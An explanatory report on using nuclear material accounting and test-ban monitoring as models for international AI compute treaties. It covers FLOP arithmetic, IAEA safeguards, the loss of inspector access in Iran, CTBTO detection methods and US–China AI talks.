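# Nuclear Material Accounting and Nuclear Test Bans as Models for AI Compute Treaties

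## Two kinds of nuclear limit and the AI proposals that borrow them

Nuclear arms control consists of the treaties and inspections that states use to limit the spread, number and testing of nuclear weapons. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and officials have used it as a model for treaties on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), particularly on compute, the processing power needed to build and run AI systems. Some proposals would count and cap the specialised chips that supply compute. Others would cap the compute a developer may use to build a single system, and several would do both.

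Each of these ideas has a nuclear precedent. In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. This is a stock limit, a rule on how much of something a party may hold or make. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a use limit, a rule on what a party may do. It banned underground weapon tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons of TNT but did not require either country to give up any plutonium.

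Stock limits and use limits call for different evidence. Inspectors check a stock limit by measuring the material on site, and they can repeat the measurement later. A breach of a use limit is an event that somebody has to detect, and a nuclear test is over in a moment. But other countries can detect a large enough explosion from thousands of kilometres away, without anyone's permission.

Neither kind of evidence is enough by itself to keep a country in an agreement. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, while inspectors were still confirming that Iran was keeping to its 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium.

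### Fissile material and test explosions

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the fast chain reaction of a bomb. A neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split further nuclei until the material blows itself apart about a millionth of a second later. Natural uranium cannot do this because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that keeps such a reaction going. Weapon designers want roughly 90%. To enrich uranium to that level, a state turns it into a gas and spins it through thousands of centrifuges, which separate molecules that differ in weight by about one per cent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it chemically from dangerously radioactive spent fuel.

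Both routes take large, specialised plants and usually years of work. In the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, roughly 90% of the money went on producing the material and about 10% on the weapons themselves. A state without fissile material cannot build a bomb, however good its physicists are, and a state with enough of it has completed most of the work. This is why the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, concentrates on material. It cannot just ask states to give up producing the material, because the same centrifuges and reactors also serve civilian power stations.

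Testing comes later, and a state can sometimes skip it. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, a simple one in which a gun fired one piece of uranium into another. It did test the plutonium bomb, in New Mexico in July 1945, because that design was harder to get right. Explosives had to squeeze a metal sphere evenly from all sides. The United States went on to carry out more than a thousand tests, for purposes that included making warheads small enough for missiles, developing the hydrogen bomb, and checking that stockpiled weapons were safe and would work. A test ban therefore does little to stop a crude first bomb, which is the target of material controls, but it can hinder later improvements in design.

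Four treaties carry most of the weight in the comparison with AI.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | What it limits | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Use: no nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water; underground tests remain legal | In force since 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | Stock: states without nuclear weapons may not acquire them and must place their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards | In force since 1970 |
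| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Use: no American or Soviet (now Russian) underground weapon test above 150 kilotons | In force since 1990 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | 1996 | Use: no nuclear explosions of any size | Not in force |

The NPT is an unusual stock limit. It sets the number of bombs at zero for nearly every state but does not cap civilian uranium or plutonium, so long as inspectors can account for them. A treaty that capped chips would be stricter in form than the NPT, and one that only registered them would be closer to it. The sensors for monitoring compliance with the CTBT are already running, but the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

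### Chips, training runs and one formula

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known is Nvidia's H100, and analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals the capacity of one H100. Developers use AI chips for training and inference. In a training run, the chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The same chips can do either job, much as one enrichment plant can supply a power station or a weapon.

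Two units measure the work, and they are easy to confuse. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations performed in total. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs them. For a training run the two are related by a multiplication:

**total FLOP = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it sustains in practice. It is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

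California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. At an assumed 40% utilisation, each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. The run would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips, 290 days on 10,000 chips and nearly eight years on 1,000 chips.

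A cap on chips limits the first factor on the right-hand side. If the treaty counts in H100-equivalents, it limits the product of the first two, so a party can't evade the cap by replacing old chips with faster ones. The cap then limits the rate of computation, but the total can still grow for as long as the chips keep running, so a party that waits long enough can reach any figure. A cap on training runs limits the left-hand side and leaves the other factors free. A developer could own a million chips, train one model after another just below the limit, and use the rest of its capacity for inference.

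So both caps limit the same quantity, and each covers a gap left by the other. Together, they mostly delay a violation. Suppose a treaty forbids runs above 10^26 FLOP and also limits each party to 10,000 H100-equivalents. A party that breaks the first rule but keeps the second would need 116 days to reach the run limit at perfect utilisation, and about 290 days at the 40% assumed above. The chip cap therefore determines how long the other parties have to discover the prohibited run. If the cheating party also has uncounted chips, that time shrinks in proportion.

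The formula also shows that the nuclear labels fit only loosely. A bomb consumes its plutonium, but a chip can be reused for another training run, so chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. The match between a training run and a test explosion is looser still. A state learns from a test how well its weapon works, but it could have built the weapon without testing. A model cannot exist without a training run. A limit on training therefore serves part of the purpose that control of fissile material serves for bombs, even where its form, a numerical threshold on an activity, comes from the test bans.

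### How the comparison entered AI policy

Scholars were drawing on nuclear history before the recent surge in AI. In 2021 Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe published a study of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The idea reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. In March Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it, called in *Time* for a ceiling on the computing power used in any training run and for tracking all AI chips sold. In May OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect efforts above some threshold of capability or compute. In June António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but that only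 member states could create one.

The slogan "an IAEA for AI" left open what the inspectors would inspect. The IAEA counts nuclear material. It was not set up to detect test explosions and has no authority over how many warheads the nuclear powers keep.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) had already treated the analogy more exactly that April. It focuses on verification, or checking that parties comply, which earlier research on the analogy had not examined closely. The study sorts nuclear agreements into three families. Under the non-proliferation treaties, states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations. The American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties on missiles and other ready-to-use weapons relied on satellites, and later on declarations and site visits too. For test bans, analysts use sensors, including an international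 network of about 300 stations. AI proposals draw mainly on the first and third families. The second covers finished weapons, and a finished model is a poor counterpart to a missile because anyone who has the file can copy it.

Baker finds that the strongest widely used version in each family of these systems has had no known major failure. The evidence is limited, though, because Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation against each system, and any violation that nobody noticed would be missing from that count. Earlier, weaker versions did fail. The IAEA's first system for whole countries focused on the sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection, and governments strengthened the rules as a result.

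Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying a treaty on large-scale AI training would be no worse than ones that negotiators had already managed in the nuclear case. Baker counts a difficulty as managed if states adopted a nuclear system that faced a similar or greater one, and the system worked. To prepare, engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check what chips are doing while protecting secrets, and governments would have to set up a first, incomplete verification system that they could tighten quickly once the political will arrived. Baker's reason for the second step is that every one of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one.

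The argument depends heavily on those conditions. It covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and it assumes that verification mechanisms built into the chips can be made to work, relying on a technical proposal that Yonadav Shavit published at about the same time. It also assumes that ordinary consumer chips can't be used to evade verification. Baker grants that states may tolerate less intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons because they rank AI security lower, though that might change as the risks become more pressing.

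The study's sample rules all limit use. One would require a training run to stop once the model's skill at cyberattacks reached a set level. But the inspections the study sketches start from accounts of chips, so they would check a limit on use with a method that nuclear arms control uses for limits on stocks. Most of the difficulty in the AI case comes from this mismatch, because inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing.

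### Where the politics stands

There is no binding international limit on compute, either for chips or for training runs. Laws that mention a FLOP figure impose duties above it but do not prohibit exceeding it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk.

The nearest thing to a stock limit is the set of export controls that the United States unilaterally imposes on China. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese orders for it were few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department had extended the controls to overseas data centres where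 Chinese firms rent computing power. The extension makes sense under the formula, because a rented chip in a third country adds as many FLOP to a training run as one the developer owns.

The United States and China have so far only held talks on AI. The first dialogue took place in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, whose announcement is reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account. The American account is the same in substance but uses the term "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

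Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan notes that they are not arms control, because they include no means of enforcement or verification and do not restrain either country's AI development. Confidence-building measures can come before treaties. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August, though the Cuban missile crisis prompted both, and the hotline may not have led to the treaty. The dialogue falls short of Baker's second preparation because it does not yet have a verification system to tighten.

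The first of two events due in November, a meeting between Trump and Xi around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, took place. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains this, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both saw some minimal safeguards as a good thing. Asked what minimal meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The understanding is a use limit of a sort, but it covers who decides on an attack, not compute.

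The second was the next round of the official dialogue. The Shenzhen meeting seems not to have counted as that round, since Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary of 24 November on what the dialogue should take up next, still carried a caption listing the round as set for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date as the 27th and reported that preparations were running through the trade channel, where Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round. As of early December, it is unclear whether the officials met that day, and no result is publicly known. Trump and Xi are due to meet again within days, for the fourth time this year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of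 AI, and a compute treaty would have to overcome that opposition.

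## How nuclear material is counted and checked

The NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to have comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Plant operators keep records of this material, a national authority reports them to the IAEA, and inspectors compare them with what they find in the plants. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* describes this accounting as fundamental, with seals and cameras as complementary measures.

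The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have lighter obligations. Each gives the IAEA a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The United States and China, the two countries a compute treaty would need most, have therefore never had to account to international inspectors for all their nuclear material.

### From the declaration to the yearly stock-taking

A state starts reporting on a new plant before any nuclear material arrives. It sends the IAEA the plant's layout, the expected quantities and flows of material, and the operator's measurement methods. Inspectors check the finished building against this description and may recheck it for as long as the plant exists. Full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or fuel-making, so it does not cover ore in a mine. The accounts also cannot show a plant that the state kept secret, so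 inspectors have to find such plants by other means.

The IAEA then divides the plant into material balance areas. In each one, it must be possible to measure everything that enters or leaves and to take stock of everything inside. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel and extracts the plutonium, might have one area for the incoming fuel, one for the chemical separation and one for the finished product. Smaller areas make a loss easier to locate, and they keep the quantities in each balance low enough to measure well. If the state asks, the IAEA can draw a separate area around a process step that involves trade secrets.

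Operators record every change in an area's stock, batch by batch. Imports, deliveries from other areas and plutonium formed in reactor fuel increase the stock. Shipments, measured waste, fission and radioactive decay reduce it. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so a store of plutonium shrinks slightly even when none is removed. When a batch moves between areas, the sender and the receiver each report its quantity, and the IAEA tests whether measurement error can explain any difference.

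About once a year the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring and listing all the nuclear material in the area. The operator first tries to empty the equipment, but some material always stays behind in pipes and filters. The operator has to estimate this residue with models, which are less accurate than weighing. Some of it comes out only when workers dismantle the plant.

Inspectors arrive during or shortly after the stock-taking. They compare the operator's list with the state's reports, count containers, weigh some of them, and use radiation detectors to test the contents without opening the containers. They also take small samples for laboratory analysis. Because they can't measure everything, they check the operator's instruments too, for example by having the operator measure reference material that the IAEA supplies.

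### The balance and its remainder

At the end of the period, the operator and the inspectors each work out the same sum:

**MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock**

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". "Receipts" here covers every recorded increase, and "shipments" covers every recorded decrease. Suppose an area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,950 kg. The books then show 550 kg. If the stock-taking finds 530 kg, the MUF is 20 kg.

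Whether 20 kg is alarming depends on the kind of plant. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities, where the material stays in sealed, individually numbered units such as fuel assemblies. Inspectors can count the units, read their numbers and check that nobody has opened them. The MUF should be exactly zero, and any other figure points to a problem, often a clerical mistake. AI chips would also be items, which is a large part of why a chip register is appealing.

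Enrichment, fuel-making and reprocessing plants handle material in bulk, as gas, powder or liquid, so operators can't count it item by item. They weigh it or measure its volume, then multiply by a concentration taken from a sample, and each step adds an error. Because of these errors and the residue left in pipes, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is very unlikely to be exactly zero. It can be negative, which means the operator found more material than the books show. If nothing is missing and the measurements have no consistent bias, gains should be about as common as losses.

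Since the 1970s the IAEA has had figures for how accurately each type of bulk plant should be able to close its balance. The expected standard error is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for a waste store. Because the error is a percentage, it grows in kilograms with the size of the plant, while the amount of material needed for a bomb stays the same.

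### How much matters, and how soon

The IAEA calls that amount a significant quantity. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kg of the uranium-235 it contains. These figures include an allowance for material that a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so they differ from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so 8 kg is not an especially cautious figure.

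The time available to inspectors depends on the form of the material. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each form into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else, and it considers these estimates when setting inspection schedules. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary lists the resulting timeliness goals, which apply unless the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

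| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

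The goals concern abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once. The yearly balance is meant to catch slower diversion, in which a state removes a little at a time. For the most dangerous material, the goal allows more time than a state is estimated to need to make weapon parts. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish making the weapon's parts well before the next monthly visit, though it would still have to assemble them.

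### The arithmetic of a large plant

Japan planned for its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. At that rate, a measurement error of 1% gives the yearly balance a standard error of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Inspectors have to choose a level of MUF at which to raise an alarm. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the level is 1.645 standard errors above zero, or about 132 kg. A real loss moves the whole curve upwards. To trigger the alarm 95% of the time, the loss has to be a further 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level. That makes about 3.3 standard errors in all:

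**3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg**

So the plant could lose enough plutonium for 33 bombs before the yearly balance gave a reliable warning. If someone took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing. The glossary also gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false-alarm rate, and at that rate the detectable loss rises to about 318 kg. More accurate instruments reduce the detectable loss only in proportion to the measurement error. With an error of 0.5% and a 5% false-alarm rate, it would be 132 kg, still more than 16 significant quantities.

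The operator of such a plant could remove material, keep accurate records and rely on measurement error to hide the loss. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). The operator could also falsify the records so that the balance comes out near zero, but then the containers would hold less than their labels show, and inspectors can detect this by measuring them. To cover both methods, inspectors also calculate their own MUF, replacing the operator's figures with their own measurements wherever they have them.

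Operators can improve the chance of detecting a theft by closing the balance more often. In near-real-time accounting, they keep detailed data on every item, including estimates of the material inside the equipment, and share it with the IAEA almost immediately. If the plant in the example closed its balance monthly, each balance would cover about 667 kg. At the same 1% error, the standard error would fall to 6.7 kg and the detectable loss to 22 kg. The chance of detecting an 8 kg theft within a single month would rise from 6% to about 33%.

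That calculation somewhat overstates how well the method works. It ignores the error in estimating the contents of a running plant, and twelve monthly tests produce more false alarms than one yearly test. With a 5% risk of a false alarm each month, a plant that diverted nothing would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

Slow theft is harder to detect because inspectors have to add the months together again. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the smallest loss inspectors can detect over the year is about 76 kg. If the errors share a cause, such as a gauge on the inlet tank that always reads high, they don't cancel, and the figure goes back to 264 kg. Repeating a measurement doesn't remove a shared error, which inspectors can find only by comparing the instrument with a known standard.

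Japan's older reprocessing plant at Tokai shows how errors build up over a plant's lifetime. In January 2003 the Japanese science ministry disclosed that the plant had extracted about 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, some 206 kg less than the estimated yield of the fuel it had processed. The gap was about 3%, but it would have been enough plutonium for about 25 bombs. It averaged 8 kg a year, one significant quantity, for a quarter of a century. By that April officials had revised the unexplained amount down to 59 kg. They attributed much of the rest to plutonium that had gone into waste or decayed, and to errors in the original estimate, which was based on calculations of what reactors should have produced. The shortfall was never found to be a theft, but it took years to explain on paper.

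### Sampling, seals and cameras

Inspectors face a simpler problem in a store full of sealed cans, where each can either holds what its label shows or does not. They don't need to open every can. Let N be the number of items, d the number that a cheater would have to falsify, and b the chance of missing all of them that inspectors are willing to accept. If they test n items at random, any one falsified item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d escape is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself d times. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the IAEA's basic sampling formula:

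**n = N(1 − b^(1/d))**

Suppose a store contains 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. A cheater who wants 8 kg has to empty four of them (d = 4). For a 90% chance of catching the theft (b = 0.1), inspectors have to test 88 cans. For a 50% chance they need to test 32, and for a 20% chance, 11. The IAEA uses all three detection probabilities, which it calls high, medium and low.

The cheater could also take 40 grams from each of the 200 cans, which yields the same 8 kg. Any can that inspectors pick would then be a falsified one, but it would be only 2% short, and a quick radiation check would probably miss that. Inspectors therefore use quick checks on many items to find empty cans or dummies, and precise laboratory analysis on a few to find small shortages. The formula holds only if the measurements are accurate enough to detect a falsified item.

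An inspection establishes what was in the store on one day. To avoid starting again at the next visit, the IAEA needs continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the items are and whether anybody has touched them. Seals provide part of this record. Some are wire loops with a unique marking, and others pass light through a fibre-optic cable and log every opening electronically. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor doors, pools and transfer routes while inspectors are away, and send their data straight to IAEA offices if the state agrees.

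Someone may cut a seal in an emergency, or a camera may lose power, even when nobody has stolen anything. The IAEA then measures the material again to check whether any is missing. Seals and cameras therefore save work only as long as inspectors can remeasure the material when something goes wrong. For material that is hard to measure, the agency normally uses two independent devices.

These methods also help where the accounting is weakest. A thief who could hide the loss of 264 kg of plutonium in a large plant's material balance would still have to carry it past detectors at the exits. For plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's rules allow continuous inspection, in which inspectors may witness the main operations as they happen. A plant could also hide a loss by borrowing material from another plant on inspection day. Inspectors counter this by visiting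 both plants at once or by arriving at random with little notice. The IAEA can calculate a detection probability for its accounting but can't do so as easily for a camera, so inspectors' confidence in large bulk plants rests partly on judgement.

### Iran since June 2025

All of this depends on inspectors having access to facilities, which the IAEA lost in Iran in 2025. Until June of that year, inspectors were in Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. Israel began bombing several of those facilities on 13 June, and the United States struck three on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. This chronology comes from the Persian text of the IAEA's latest report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published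 in November 2026.

The two sides did try to restart inspections. In September 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, and Iran's foreign minister signed an arrangement in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return to all declared facilities. By November, inspectors had visited many of the sites that the strikes had not affected, according to Grossi's statement to the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). On 20 November the board asked for regular reports on the location, amount and form of the enriched uranium, and Iran told the IAEA the same day that the Cairo arrangement was over. A second war with Israel and the United States began in late February 2026, and its most intense fighting lasted until April.

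In the report of 13 November 2026, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of it, and they also do not know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is. In the three months before the report, the only site they had been able to visit was the Bushehr power plant, where they went twice. Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material.

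Most of the concern is about the 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of this kind of material within a month, but by the time of the report inspectors had not had access to it for 17 months. The IAEA estimates that a state with the necessary workshops could turn uranium compounds of this kind into bomb parts in one to three weeks.

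The uncertainty extends to an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors have still not seen it. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors therefore have not taken the first step of accounting, which is to check the building against its description.

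None of this is evidence that Iran has diverted anything. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged it likely that the 60% uranium had survived the June 2025 strikes, and a year after the strikes Grossi said the widespread impression was that it had not moved. But the IAEA would have to measure the material to confirm this, and its safeguards conclusions are only as reliable as its most recent check. In September 2026 its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

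Iran argues that it has no duty to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. It told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear facilities. It has also accused Israel and the United States of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. Military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Whether or not the accusation is fair, an exact record of where a state keeps its uranium would help anyone planning to bomb those sites, so a state that fears an attack has a reason to withhold it. Grossi has promised that his inspectors will try to protect confidential information, and he has proposed that they return gradually.

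If inspectors return, they can't resume the old accounts, because the seals and cameras stopped providing an unbroken record in 2025. Iran would have to declare what it holds now, and the inspectors would have to measure all of it again. If they found 400 kg instead of 440.9, the missing 41 kg would contain almost exactly one significant quantity of uranium-235. It might have burned, leaked or been buried in the bombing, or somebody might have taken it, and the balance would be the same in either case.

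## How nuclear test bans are monitored

Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium when they lost access to it. Monitoring a test ban depends much less on access, because a nuclear explosion sends energy through rock, water or air, and instruments in other countries record it. An AI training run produces no comparable signal. The largest network of instruments for detecting nuclear explosions belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which formally exists only to prepare for the treaty's entry into force.

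### What an explosion gives off

An underground nuclear explosion vaporises the rock around it and pushes outwards in every direction. Roughly one per cent of its energy, often less, travels away as seismic waves, the fastest of which cross the Earth in about 20 minutes. An underwater explosion makes sound, which a layer of the deep ocean carries for thousands of kilometres. An explosion in the air produces infrasound, which is too low for people to hear and travels almost as far. Wherever the explosion happens, the splitting of atoms leaves radioactive products, some of which may reach the open air.

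The CTBTO's International Monitoring System has a network of stations for each of these signals. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how much of the system is complete.

| Network | What it records | Stations planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Waves through the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
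| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | 73 |

Sixteen laboratories support the radionuclide stations. The organisation's annual budget is about $130 million (CTBTO, 2026), which is low by the standards of arms control. The organisation sends both the raw data and its own analysis to every state that has signed the treaty, so a state making an accusation and the state it accuses can work from the same recordings.

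The monitoring stations are in 89 countries, and a host country can interrupt data from those on its territory. In August 2019, an explosion near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five nuclear specialists, and four Russian radionuclide stations then stopped sending data for days. The network relies on overlapping coverage from stations in neighbouring countries, which the host can't interrupt.

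### From signal to verdict

To detect seismic signals, software at each station compares the strength of the ground's motion over a few seconds with its strength over a longer period. If the ratio passes a set level, the software logs the arrival of a signal. Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that this method works on signals of any shape but misses weak signals that a more specific search would find. Many stations are arrays, which are groups of sensors spread over an area. Adding the sensors' recordings together can increase the ratio of signal to noise by up to the square root of the number of sensors, so 16 sensors can improve on one by up to a factor of four.

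Waves reach nearer stations sooner, so the software next locates the event by searching for one place and time that would explain the arrivals at several stations. A single station can give a rough position from the direction of the waves and the time between the fast and slow ones, but the error may be large. Analysts then review the software's list of events, remove false matches and look for events it missed.

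Analysts then have to determine whether the event was an explosion. More than ten thousand earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, about the size of a very small nuclear test in hard rock, so most of the work is ruling events out. An event 50 kilometres down must be an earthquake because nobody can place a bomb that deep. For shallow events, analysts compare the strength of two types of wave. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and mainly produces compressional waves, or P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock along their path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves that shake the ground from side to side. P waves that are strong relative to the shear waves therefore point to an explosion.

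Tibi, in *Discrimination of seismic events (2006-2020) in North Korea Using P/Lg amplitude ratios*, used a ratio of this kind to sort North Korean events, including the country's six declared tests and two events of magnitude 3.6 to 3.8 more than 300 kilometres from the test site. Comparing an event with recordings of past events also helps. In February 2022 an event of magnitude 4.8 occurred near China's test site at Lop Nur. An explosion of that magnitude would have had a yield of a few kilotons. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that the event's waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past Chinese tests.

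Seismic waves can reveal an explosion, but a large chemical blast produces much the same waves as a nuclear one. Proof that the explosion was nuclear has to come from its radioactive products. The most useful is xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and can seep through cracks in rock that traps other products. Monitoring uses four radioactive forms of xenon, with half-lives from about nine hours to twelve days. The CTBTO plans xenon detectors at 40 of its radionuclide stations and had certified 26 by the end of 2025.

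Radioactive xenon also escapes from civilian nuclear facilities. The largest sources are a few factories that make molybdenum-99, which hospitals use to produce the tracer for millions of medical scans. Together they release several times as much xenon as all the world's power reactors. Making molybdenum-99 involves irradiating uranium for several days and dissolving it soon afterwards, which releases a mixture of xenon isotopes that resembles a bomb's more closely than a power reactor's does. To distinguish a test from these releases, analysts compare the proportions of the isotopes and run weather models backwards to see where the air at a detector came from. A station downwind of an isotope factory detects xenon constantly, so a faint leak from a test may go unnoticed there. Some producers have promised to capture more of the gas.

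Within hours of a suspicious event, the CTBTO tells governments the event's location, time, depth and magnitude, and it adds any radionuclide findings later. It does not rule on whether anyone broke the treaty, which leaves the final judgement about an event to the member states (Osugi, 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*).

### From magnitude to yield

To enforce a total ban, monitors only have to show that a nuclear explosion took place. A threshold such as the 150 kilotons of 1974 also requires them to measure it. For well-contained explosions in hard rock, seismologists commonly use this relation:

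**mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y)**

Here mb is the body-wave magnitude, which seismologists calculate from the P waves, and Y is the yield in kilotons. The formula gives a magnitude of 4.45 for 1 kiloton and 6.08 for 150 kilotons. Because magnitude rises with the logarithm of yield, an explosion 150 times as large has a magnitude only about 1.6 units higher, and a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. If the magnitude is wrong by 0.1, the yield is wrong by about 36%, and if it is wrong by 0.2, the yield is wrong by a factor of almost two.

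The constant 4.45 suits old, cold and rigid parts of the Earth's crust, such as eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out most of its large underground tests. The United States tested in Nevada, above a hotter layer of the mantle that absorbs more of the short waves used for this magnitude. One published fit for Nevada is:

**mb = 3.92 + 0.81 × log10(Y)**

The Nevada relation gives a magnitude of only 5.68 for 150 kilotons. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 6.08, from which an analyst using the Nevada relation would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons. The test would be legal, but its yield would appear to be about three times the limit.

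### The dispute over Soviet compliance

American analysts knew the yields of U.S. tests in Nevada but had very few confirmed yields for Soviet tests in Kazakhstan. They corrected for the difference between the sites but disagreed about how large the correction should be. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests had likely violated the 150-kiloton limit, while conceding the evidence was ambiguous. Many academic seismologists thought the government's correction was too small.

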